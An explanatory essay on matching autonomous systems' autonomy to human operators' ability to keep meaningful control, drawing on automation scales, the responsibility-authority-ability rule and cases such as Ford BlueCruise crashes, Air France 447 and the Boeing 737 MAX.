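# Matching an Autonomous System's Autonomy to the Human's Ability to Keep Meaningful Control

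## Autonomy, control and ability: the terms and the question

Many machines now do part of a dangerous job by themselves while a person remains responsible for the result. Cars, aircraft, weapons and surgical robots do this to some degree, as do AI agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks with little guidance. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, treats how to divide the work between them as a design question. The more a machine does alone, the more its designers have to consider what the person in charge can still perceive, decide and do. People use the field's main terms in different ways, so this section defines them with a single example.

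On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with Ford's BlueCruise system engaged. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, calls BlueCruise hands-free partial driving automation. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver is expected to watch the road. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the center lane. According to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*, the Ford's driver was looking at the infotainment display just before the car hit the Honda at 74 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The trade magazine Collision Repair Mag reported that investigators found neither the Ford's driver nor the system had braked or steered in the last moments. In a statement carried by the news site KTVZ, Ford said the investigation found no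 defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

The driver was the *operator*, the person who uses or supervises a system while it runs. The car's *autonomy* was the extent to which it perceived, decided and acted without the driver's involvement, which was large for lane and speed and small for hazards. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes such systems as built on the understanding that the driver does the rest of the driving, including detecting hazards. That understanding gave the driver a *responsibility*, a duty assigned beforehand for which others can hold a person to account afterwards. The driver also had *authority*, or permission, to overrule the car by braking or steering at any moment. But the driver lacked *ability*, meaning the skill, information, time and other resources that a person needs to perceive, choose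 and act adequately in a given situation. The driver presumably knew how to brake, but someone looking at a screen lacks the information that a car has stopped ahead, and at 74 mph the distance closes by about 33 meters every second.

If the driver had looked up and braked, that would have been a *take-over*, the return of control from machine to person. The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both this crash and a second one, in Philadelphia eight days later, in which another Mach-E killed two people. Overreliance is closely related to what researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*, the loss of awareness and skill in someone who watches a task instead of doing it. The board asked Ford to improve driver attention and reduce excessive speeding. A cap on speed would be one of the system's *operating limits*, the places, times, conditions and tasks that designers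 restrict it to in advance. A car that took on more or less of the driving depending on whether the driver was paying attention would be an example of *adaptive automation*.

This arrangement is common. Drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by the fall of 2026, Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

### Control as a loop

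*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control as enough influence on a situation that it develops, or stays, in the way the controlling agent prefers. Influence counts as control only above a threshold, which a driver reaches by braking in time but a passenger does not reach by shouting a warning.

The mechanism is a feedback loop, an idea taken from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. The controller perceives the situation, chooses what to do based on what it already knows, acts, and then perceives what the action has changed. Military writers use a four-step version, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the former fighter pilot John Boyd drew up to describe war. Every step depends on the one before it. In San Antonio the brake pedal was within reach, but the driver's loop broke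 down at perceiving, so the driver had no basis for deciding to brake. The car was running its own loop to control lane and speed, which did not respond to the Honda either.

Flemisch and colleagues conclude from this model that any controller, human or machine, needs a minimum of both ability and autonomy. Ability means perceiving and acting and, as situations become more complex, reasoning and learning too. Autonomy here means freedom to act. When other forces push a situation too strongly, they argue, the controller's effect on it can still be called influence but no longer control.

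A simple way to test the argument is to take away one requirement at a time. Put the San Antonio driver in the back seat, wide awake and staring at the stopped Honda. This person can perceive the danger and knows what ought to happen, but has no pedal. Now put the driver back in front, with a pedal and a screen to look at. This person is free to brake and has no idea that there is a reason to. Neither is in control. The two failures call for different remedies, though, and this matters for everything that designers try later. They can supply freedom by fitting a pedal or a stop button. They cannot fit ability in the same way, because it depends on the person's training, on their attention and on the state they are in that night. (Philosophers recognize a similar pair of conditions, knowledge and freedom, for holding someone morally responsible, and they dispute whether people can still meet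 them as machines do more.)

### What the scales of automation grade

Engineers use *levels of automation* to grade how a task is divided between the machine and the person. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. The scale has ten levels, given here roughly in the form that later became standard.

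| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
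| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the person |

The levels grade who decides and, toward the top, how much the person is told. Sheridan later observed with some concern that people had taken them more seriously than expected. One difficulty is that a system rarely has a single level. BlueCruise adjusts the steering without the driver's approval, which puts it at level 7 or above, but the driver must watch for hazards, which is close to level 1.

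Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the task into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a low or a high degree, independently of the others. Because the functions closely follow the control loop, the model gives a profile of where in the loop the machine has replaced the person. This profile is more useful than one number. Calling a weapon "autonomous", for example, conveys very little without naming the function. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, point out that some precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves but do not choose their targets, while the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but has no autonomy in moving,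 navigating or triggering.

The usual reference for cars is the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from SAE, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. It defines six levels of driving automation: 0 (none), 1 (driver assistance), 2 (partial), 3 (conditional), 4 (high) and 5 (full). Flemisch and colleagues trace it to a scale that Flemisch and other co-authors published in 2008 and derived from the relationship between a rider and a horse. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. According to a plain-language chart from SAE (2021), the person in the driver's seat must supervise constantly up to Level 2 and must drive when the feature requests it at Level 3. Level 4 and 5 features will not require anyone to take over, but Level 4 features work only under limited conditions, while Level 5 features work under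 all. BlueCruise is partial automation, so it belongs at Level 2. In March 2026 Newsday reported that no fully autonomous vehicle was on sale to the American public, so private owners of automated cars still had a part in driving them.

The SAE levels grade a role. SAE states explicitly that this is the role expected from the system's design, "not necessarily" anyone's actual performance, and that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. This is a sensible way to write a standard, but it also means that the San Antonio driver, who was looking at a display, and the Philadelphia driver, who by Jalopnik's account was intoxicated and looking at a phone, were at Level 2 in exactly the same sense as a sober driver watching the road.

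The other scales have the same gap. Parasuraman and colleagues come nearest to closing it, because they make human performance the main criterion for choosing a level and say a designer should first consider the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Ability then informs the choice of level, but the level itself still describes the machine's share of the work. An engineer can tell from "Level 2" what the driver should be doing, but no scale of automation records whether a particular driver can do it an hour into a night drive.

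### Approving, watching and doing neither

A coarser classification, common in discussions of weapons, is based on whether a person can approve or stop the system's actions. A person is *in the loop* if the system waits for their approval before each action (level 5 in the table). A person is *on the loop* if they watch the system act and can stop it (roughly level 6), as the BlueCruise driver does. A person is *out of the loop* if they can neither approve nor stop what the system does once it is running.

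These positions describe a person's assigned role, and a person can hold that role without having the control it implies. The San Antonio driver was supposed to be on the loop but was in fact out of it. A person whose approval is required can have just as little control. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve the strikes a system recommends exercises little, if any, judgment. Someone who only watches, but has good information and enough time, may well have more control than someone who approves two hundred actions an hour.

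People who are out of the loop may also have had a say earlier. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes Amoroso and Tamburrini's classification of weapons policies. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event. Under "supervised autonomy", people monitor the weapon at all times and intervene when necessary. Under "boxed autonomy", a person sets operating limits by confining the system to an operational box, before anyone knows exactly what it will encounter. Flemisch and colleagues call this last kind of control indirect and warn that it weakens as the delay and the complexity grow.

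The word "autonomous" also tends to blur the difference between what a system can do and what it is allowed to do. SAE keeps the two apart by assigning the level to the feature in use. A car may have features of several levels, but while a Level 2 feature is running, the driver has Level 2 duties, whatever else the car can do. Tesla's driver-assistance software is a less clear case. The company sold it as Full Self-Driving and later added "(Supervised)" to the name, after experts and regulators complained that drivers must in fact keep their eyes on the road and be ready to take over. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, now intends to make several hundred thousand of the cars that customers already drive fully automatic. For the owners, this would mainly change what the cars are allowed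 to do. A new name or setting would not show whether the cars can drive well enough to justify that permission.

A system's design also gives permissions to people. Condon describes a crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, in which a Tesla ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB concluded that the driver had overridden it by pressing hard on the accelerator. The design let the driver override the software without checking whether the person was the better driver at that moment. A design rule with its own history addresses how far authority ought to depend on ability, for people as well as machines.

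### "Meaningful human control"

The weapons debate also produced the term "meaningful human control". In 2012 the US Department of Defense directed that autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Firlej and Taeihagh consider arguably the first official reference to the idea. The term itself came from Article 36, a British organization that campaigns on weapons. Calvert traces it to 2013, while Flemisch and colleagues credit a 2014 memorandum by L. Boillot, which Article 36 published for delegates to United Nations talks.

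*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper that Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, explains the reasoning behind the phrase most clearly. Its first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. Its second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise is why the control must be "meaningful". Roff and Moyes concede that the word mainly signals that the concept still needs a definition, and that states may disagree even about what people should control: the technology, the wider situation or, as Article 36 had urged, each individual attack. They do suggest that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, that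 the user should have accurate information, that a person should be able to act and intervene in time, and that someone should be accountable. Information and time to act are parts of ability as defined above, so the concept included the person's condition from early on.

The phrase passed from weapons to cars, where researchers worried that drivers who give up part of the control leave a gap in responsibility, and more recently to medicine. Calvert notes that surgical robots mostly reproduce a surgeon's movements under hands-on supervision, so there is little doubt yet about who controls them. But a scale of surgical autonomy from 0 to 5 already exists, and its top level requires no human supervision. The phrase has come to mean, broadly, control good enough that people can fairly answer for what the system does. There is still dispute over what counts as good enough, and some policymakers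 doubt that every field needs such control. Firlej and Taeihagh found that by 2018 US transport policy had stopped assuming that an automated vehicle must have a human in control, on the view that removing the driver could bring large benefits. The supervisor's ability is no longer a problem if a machine really can do without a supervisor, but it remains one wherever a person still has to answer for the outcome.

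For those cases one school of design proposes *matching*, which means setting a system's autonomy so that the people responsible for it have the ability that their remaining control requires. But a designer who measures what people can do and sets the autonomy accordingly may be relying on an ability that the setting itself will change. Parasuraman and colleagues warned in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Partial driving automation is, in principle, a match of this kind. The car takes over steering and speed, and the driver keeps the job of noticing hazards, which attentive people do well. If overreliance contributed to the crash in San Antonio, as the NTSB found, then the car's competence at steering and speed control played some part in the driver's failure to notice hazards. Can designers set a system's autonomy so that the control left to the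 human is real, and does that setting hold once the system is in use?

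## The rule that authority should not exceed ability

Designers who want to match a system's autonomy to a person's ability need some way to tell when the match has failed. Frank Flemisch and an earlier group of co-authors published a rule for this in 2012, and Flemisch and colleagues extended it in 2024. The rule puts three of the terms defined above in order of size. A person's responsibility should not be greater than their authority, and their authority should not be greater than their ability:

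responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The argument for the rule starts from the premise that control requires ability, authority and responsibility. Ability makes control possible, since nobody can steer a situation they cannot perceive or affect, and authority permits it. A driver who is able and allowed to brake still has to press the pedal, and responsibility motivates the driver to do so. Afterward, other people judge the driver by the duty the driver had and how the driver acted on it.

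Each half of the rule has its own justification. Holding people responsible for something they had no permission or no means to do is unfair, and it is unwise to give permission to someone who cannot use it properly, even if nobody ever gets the blame. Accident researchers had tied responsibility to authority by 2002, and the 2012 version of the rule added ability. Ability includes the time available, so an expert with two seconds to act may have less ability than a beginner with a minute.

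A parent and a small child crossing a busy road follow the rule without thinking about it. The child is less able to judge traffic, so the parent decides when to cross and carries the responsibility. Adults also often expect ability to bring authority or responsibility. People who think highly of their own skills want authority to match, and others may blame a bystander who could have helped someone in danger and did not.

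Because the two inequalities set only upper limits, an arrangement in which nobody is responsible for anything satisfies both. The 2012 version partly fixes this by also requiring that whoever has more control carry more responsibility. When a machine has more control, that responsibility falls on the people and companies behind it.

### A diagram of who controls how much

A diagram illustrates the rule. A horizontal line runs from fully manual, where the human has 100% of the control, to fully automated, where the machine has 100%. The two shares add up to 100% at every point. A bar above the line marks the divisions of control that the human can handle, and a bar below it marks those that the machine can handle. A division is workable only where the bars overlap.

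Let *h* be the percentage of the work that the human does. In one example, the human can handle any division of the work, but the machine needs the human to do at least 20%. The workable range is then 20 ≤ *h* ≤ 100, which rules out full automation. In another example, perhaps a difficult stretch of road, the human can manage only if the machine does at least 60% of the work, so *h* cannot exceed 40. The machine still cannot do more than 80%. The workable range is then 20 ≤ *h* ≤ 40, so both manual driving and full automation are unsafe.

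The same driver could appear in both examples, because ability in this scheme depends on both the person and the situation. Giving the human more control can also break the rule. If the road became so bad that the machine needed the human to do half the work, but the human could still do only 40%, the bars would no longer overlap. No division of control would be safe, and the car should stop.

The diagram shows authority as short stretches of the line, called levels of automation, because designers usually permit only a few divisions. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, permitted three: the car only assisted the driver, it used adaptive cruise control, or it did most of the driving. Arrows show who may switch between levels, which is a separate permission. In normal driving, HAVEit's drivers could switch freely, while the car could only suggest a change. If the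 car's sensors deteriorated, its ability bar became shorter and the most automated level was no longer available.

Other markers show who actually has control and who is responsible. A designer can then look for a permitted stretch that extends beyond someone's ability, or for a responsibility marker far from the control marker. In the extreme case, the machine does everything and the human remains responsible for all of it.

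### When the shares do not add up to 100%

The two shares always add up to 100% on the diagram, but they may not in operation, because the driver's belief about who is in control can differ from the setting in the car's software. If the driver believes the car is in control while the software is set to treat the driver as in control, each leaves the task to the other and the total falls below 100%. This is a *control deficit*. If the driver and the car both act as though they were in control, the total rises above 100% and the two may work against each other. This is a *control surplus*.

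The HAVEit researchers considered a surplus the smaller problem in a highly automated car. Drivers mainly disliked it, and they could end it by taking more control. A deficit can cause a crash, so the car gave up control only when there were clear signs that the driver had taken over. The San Antonio crash looks much like a deficit, since neither BlueCruise nor the driver was dealing with the stopped Honda.

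Flemisch and colleagues also knowingly accepted one violation of the rule in their 2012 version. When an emergency develops faster than a person can react, the driver's ability falls sharply. HAVEit's car could then take full control on its own initiative, which it could not normally do, but the driver could still override it. The driver's authority therefore exceeded their ability at that moment. Drivers kept this authority because liability law and regulations required that they could always override the automation. Flemisch and colleagues quote a provision of this kind from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle "at all times". The crash in Katy, Texas, in which a driver overrode Tesla's software by pressing the accelerator, shows how dangerous this exception can be. The exception can also be defended on safety grounds,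 but that defence depends on how far designers can trust the machine.

### Who answers for the result

The 2024 extension adds autonomy and accountability to the chain. Autonomy is again the person's own freedom to act, which differs from permission. A pilot may be permitted to raise an aircraft's nose but be unable to because a machine is pushing it down harder. Accountability means having to answer for an event afterwards. Flemisch and colleagues conclude that people have meaningful human control, and can be made accountable for it, only if they have enough ability, autonomy and authority. They also say that ability, while a system is running, depends on good awareness of the situation, a moderate workload, and trust that matches the machine's actual reliability. All of these can change within minutes.

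Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt the 2012 inequalities as part of a larger set of design requirements. One requirement is that a human's responsibility should be "commensurate with" their ability and authority to control the system, so it should be neither too great nor too small. They hold that only humans can be responsible, and they want designers to trace whatever a machine can do and is allowed to do to the responsibilities of particular people, such as engineers, managers and users. This deals with the arrangement in which nobody is responsible.

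They also say explicitly that final authority is not enough. Their example is a manager who has the last word on hiring but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations. The manager has the authority and plenty of time, and lacks only a real understanding of the candidates. That understanding would be hard to get if the system never explained its scores.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where responsibility exceeds control, and a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an accident. This protects the reputation of the technology, as the crumple zone of a car protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Flemisch and colleagues cite this as a case in which the links between ability, authority and accountability have broken.

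One of Elish's main cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. The Airbus normally blocked any pilot action that would make it stall, which means its wings would lose lift. When ice disabled the airspeed sensors, the flight computer switched to a mode without that protection and left the flying to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Under the 2012 rule, it was right for the computer to lose authority that it could no longer use safely. But the rule also applies to the pilots, and the design broke it by giving them that authority without any test of whether they could use it.

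American news reports focused on the pilots' errors, although the French investigators had also pointed to training and the system's feedback. Elish adds that US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over it. In Elish's account, automation has distributed control, but responsibility "has not scaled accordingly".

Elish concedes that recovering from the stall was a relatively simple problem and that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to solve it. A critic could therefore say that they had adequate ability and failed to use it. Elish answers that pilots who mostly monitor automated systems lose skill and awareness, and that two of the three had flown mainly highly automated Airbuses. Whether the rule was broken depends on whether ability means what a licensed pilot ought to be able to do or what these pilots could do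 that night. Only the second reading is much use to a designer, because an aircraft has to be safe with the pilots who actually fly it.

Moral crumple zones are not inevitable. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had already identified the manufacturer's fault before the story became public. Operators seem most likely to be blamed unfairly when they visibly did something wrong and the news comes out at once.

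Assigning duties according to the rule may not prevent the public from placing such blame after a crash either. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a professor there who worked on both the 2021 paper and the 2024 chapter, describes simulation studies of automated driving. Participants held the driver responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable.

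### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, the rule failed for both the machine and its operators. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer (the horizontal surface at the tail) to bring the nose down. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reported too high an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

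On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots countered the movement, but MCAS repeated it five seconds later. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, then retracted them again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS acted more than 20 times. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

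On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew discussed the two switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor, and flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabilizer was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back to stay level. The data indicate that the motor was reconnected about 32 seconds before impact. The pilots made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

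MCAS had far more authority than ability. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two, according to the US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). It could not tell a dangerous angle from a broken sensor, yet it could move the stabilizer repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority over the stabilizer as separate safety issues. In flight, this led to a control surplus, in which the pilots and the software moved the same surface in opposite directions.

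The pilots, by contrast, had all the authority they needed on paper, but their responsibility exceeded their ability. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second lowest of four hazard categories, because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it promptly. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had wrongly assumed that crews could deal with a malfunction within three seconds. The House committee's fact sheet adds that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS's first movement would have ended within ten seconds.

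Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but under easier conditions. The NTSB explains that the tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement without the sensor fault that caused it. In the real flights, that fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent emergencies to deal with first. They also knew too little about the system. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed a lack of information on how to handle the system's failures among the causes of the crash.

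On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew coped with the same sensor fault. The pilots noticed that the nose kept moving down by itself. The captain disconnected the stabilizer's motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it for good. They completed the flight by adjusting the stabilizer by hand. The task was therefore humanly possible, but two of the three crews did not manage it. A designer who assigns responsibility by what the most successful crew can do will break the rule for the others.

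The official bodies still disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. Ethiopia's final report gave repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. Investigators can use the rule to show that a design required too much of its pilots, but not to decide how to divide the blame when the pilots also made mistakes.

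Boeing's repair was closely in line with the rule. Boeing announced that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than pilots could overcome with the control column. These changes reduced the system's authority, bringing it closer to its ability. New manuals and training were meant to raise the pilots' ability.

The MAX also gives a safety reason for letting drivers override a car in an emergency. The 2012 paper considers a machine that is right and a human who is too slow. In the MAX the machine was wrong, and the pilots who survived did so because they could switch part of it off. If designers took away people's authority whenever their ability fell, people could not correct a machine that the designers had overestimated. Letting drivers override the car breaks the rule and will occasionally lead to a crash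 like the one in Katy, but it is a reasonable precaution wherever the machine's ability is in doubt.

### What the rule takes for granted

To apply the rule, a designer has to know how able people are. Boeing's estimate was wrong, and methods for estimating ability were weak across the industry. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no way to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB was still asking the FAA to develop tools for this. The 2012 paper shows ability as a bar with definite ends but gives no procedure for finding them. It does acknowledge that a machine's model of its user is mostly whatever its programmers put there in advance.

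The rule also depends on ability staying at the level the designer found. The paper that introduced the rule recognizes that ability can change from moment to moment, through drowsiness, distraction or a failing sensor, and describes shifting control in response as a key challenge. It also mentions slower changes and repeats a warning from the 1980s that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder. But its diagram does not connect people's share of control with the length of their ability bar. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are more direct, noting that drivers who are rarely engaged in driving may lose skill and that drivers with steering assistance may start to speed. A setting that satisfies the rule on the day of delivery could therefore break it a year later, even if nobody has changed the setting.

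The percentages are the weakest part. Nobody can say what 20% of driving is, for the same reason that BlueCruise has no single level of automation. In the MAX, MCAS controlled one surface for a few seconds at a time, which is a small share of control by most measures, but it was enough to bring the aircraft down. The 2012 paper acknowledges that the division of control within a level is not very precise, and that responsibility assigned in advance is hardly ever a definite number. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reject any single scale of autonomy, partly because it ignores differences between functions.

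Designers can apply the inequalities without the percentages, however. They can list the tasks a person is responsible for, then check that the person is allowed to do each one and is able to do it in the conditions where it will come up. The list might include "notice a stopped car while the system is steering" and "identify a false sensor reading while three alarms are active." This method drops the picture of a single line, and with it the assumption that the two shares must add up to 100%, so that the human loses whatever control the machine gains.

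## Whether more autonomy must mean less human control

The idea that a person and a machine divide a fixed amount of control is older than the 2012 diagram. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. Designers came to believe they had to pick a point on a single line, and that each step toward the machine took some control from the person. SAE's six levels of driving automation also lie on a single line.

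There is a good argument that more autonomy must mean less human control. An autonomous system acts without a person's involvement, so if control requires involvement, a person loses control of every decision that passes to the machine. Adding a supervisor does not obviously help. In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, a 2024 paper on ships and underwater vehicles, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues point out that if a person really checks every decision of a highly autonomous system, the system loses the speed that made it attractive, and if the person keeps pace with the system, they are no longer really checking its decisions.

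The argument assumes that control means involvement in what the system is doing at the time. Flemisch and colleagues instead define control by outcomes. A driver with power steering does less of the work to turn the wheels but has no less influence over where the car goes. If control is defined by outcomes, a person's share of the work does not determine how much control they have.

### Tracking and tracing

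Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that designers can and should combine high autonomy with human control. They first ask when people control their own actions in the way that makes them responsible. They take their answer from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 set two conditions on the mental process that leads to an action. The process must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason against the action would usually have stopped it. It must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. Someone whose severe fear of open spaces keeps them from going out to help an injured stranger in the street fails the first condition, because they recognize the reason to go but cannot act on it.

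Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this process need not take place within one person's mind. When a commander acts through a weapon, its sensors and software are part of the process that produces the action, so the two conditions apply to the people and the machine together. The conditions in this wider form are called tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it concerns how the system would respond if the facts were different. For example, a weapon that must establish whether children are near a target has to do more than get the answer right once. It would have to detect children if they were there, report none if they were not, and change its behavior as the responsible people's reasons require.

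A system can perform well and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, apparently without error. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, had a simpler version of the same fault because it responded to a sensor's reading rather than the wing's actual angle.

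*Tracing* means that people can follow the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and use who can rightly answer for it. In Calvert's fuller statement, this person must be able to act, and must understand both what the system can and cannot do and that others may hold them morally responsible for its behavior. They do not have to be in control at the moment of the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

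Tracing is harder when several people are involved. Airliners carry collision avoidance systems, and pilots normally defer to them in split-second emergencies. A pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. But no pilot can check everything, and all rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot did check, but the check could not have revealed the fault, responsibility may pass back to the engineers, inspectors or mechanics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check.

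A system can track the reasons of people other than its operator. A car that will not start when it detects alcohol on the driver's breath tracks the reasons of lawmakers and other road users, against the driver's wishes. The reasons also do not have to be good, since a system can be under meaningful human control while serving a bad goal.

An imaginary driverless shuttle that satisfies both conditions shows how far this account departs from the single scale. It carries patients between two hospital buildings at walking pace, with nobody on board to drive it and nobody watching it remotely. It stops for anything the size of a small child, and its makers have tested this in rain, in the dark, and with wheelchairs and dropped bags. When the hospital decides that the shuttle should give way to ambulances, technicians change its settings and it does so. A safety manager knows that snow blinds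 its sensors, withdraws it when snow is forecast, and has agreed to answer for any injury.

A car on the road outside has a driver who faces forward with both hands on the wheel. The car steers by the painted lines, even where roadworks have left old lines pointing at a barrier. The driver does not know this and is thinking about something else. The manufacturer's engineers assumed that drivers would catch any errors and never checked whether they could. The car fails tracking because it responds to the paint, while everyone concerned cares about the road. It also fails tracing because nobody understands both the weakness and their own duty to deal with it. A passerby would probably still say that the car, unlike the shuttle, was under human control.

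### Calvert's framework

Tracking and tracing are conditions on a whole system of people and machines, and they leave open who should do what. Calvert's 2025 paper tries to settle this with nine principles. The main one separates *proximal* control, which people exercise close to the machine's operation, from *distal* control, which they exercise earlier or from further away. A driver who brakes has proximal control, while an engineer who limits the car's speed has distal control. Tracking and tracing are two more of the principles. The other six tell designers to:

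- treat the machine, its users and the institutions around them as one system
- use the idea of meaningful control to evaluate finished systems as well as to design new ones
- keep correcting the system after it goes into use
- involve the people whom it affects
- make clear what the human and the machine each do
- build in backups

Calvert then describes three levels of control. The innermost includes the machine, its user and, for some systems, a remote supervisor. The next includes designers, manufacturers, the people who train users, and the surroundings in which the machine operates. The outermost includes government, regulators and society. Control can improve as users, and machines that learn, gain experience, or when people at the outer two levels make deliberate changes, such as a software update or a new training course.

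On this map, the driver in the San Antonio crash had proximal control and did not use it. Ford had distal control over how fast the car would go in hands-free mode and how strictly it checked the driver's attention. The NTSB, which was more distal still, tried to make Ford change both through its recommendations after the crash. An investigator using the single scale would see only the driver and the car.

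The framework shows where control could come from, but not how much control is enough, although Calvert and co-authors have proposed a numerical score for part of the question. Calvert is also optimistic that users will become more capable of exerting control as they gain experience, whereas the NTSB found that drivers had come to rely on BlueCruise too much.

### Two dimensions instead of one

Shneiderman replaces the single line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a design can score high on both. One of his examples is a device that gives morphine to hospital patients in severe pain:

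| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents doses that are too frequent or too large in total | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose |
| **Low human control** | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount at regular times | The machine chooses the doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |

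The machine in the lower right has plenty of data, but none of its sensors can measure how much pain the patient feels. The design in the upper right leaves that judgment to the patient and lets the machine choose the dose. The patient loses nothing when the machine takes over this calculation, which a patient could hardly do. The design also explains to patients why it limits the medicine. Staff in a control center monitor hundreds of pumps for power failures and other faults. For each function separately, the design in effect follows the rule that authority should not exceed ability.

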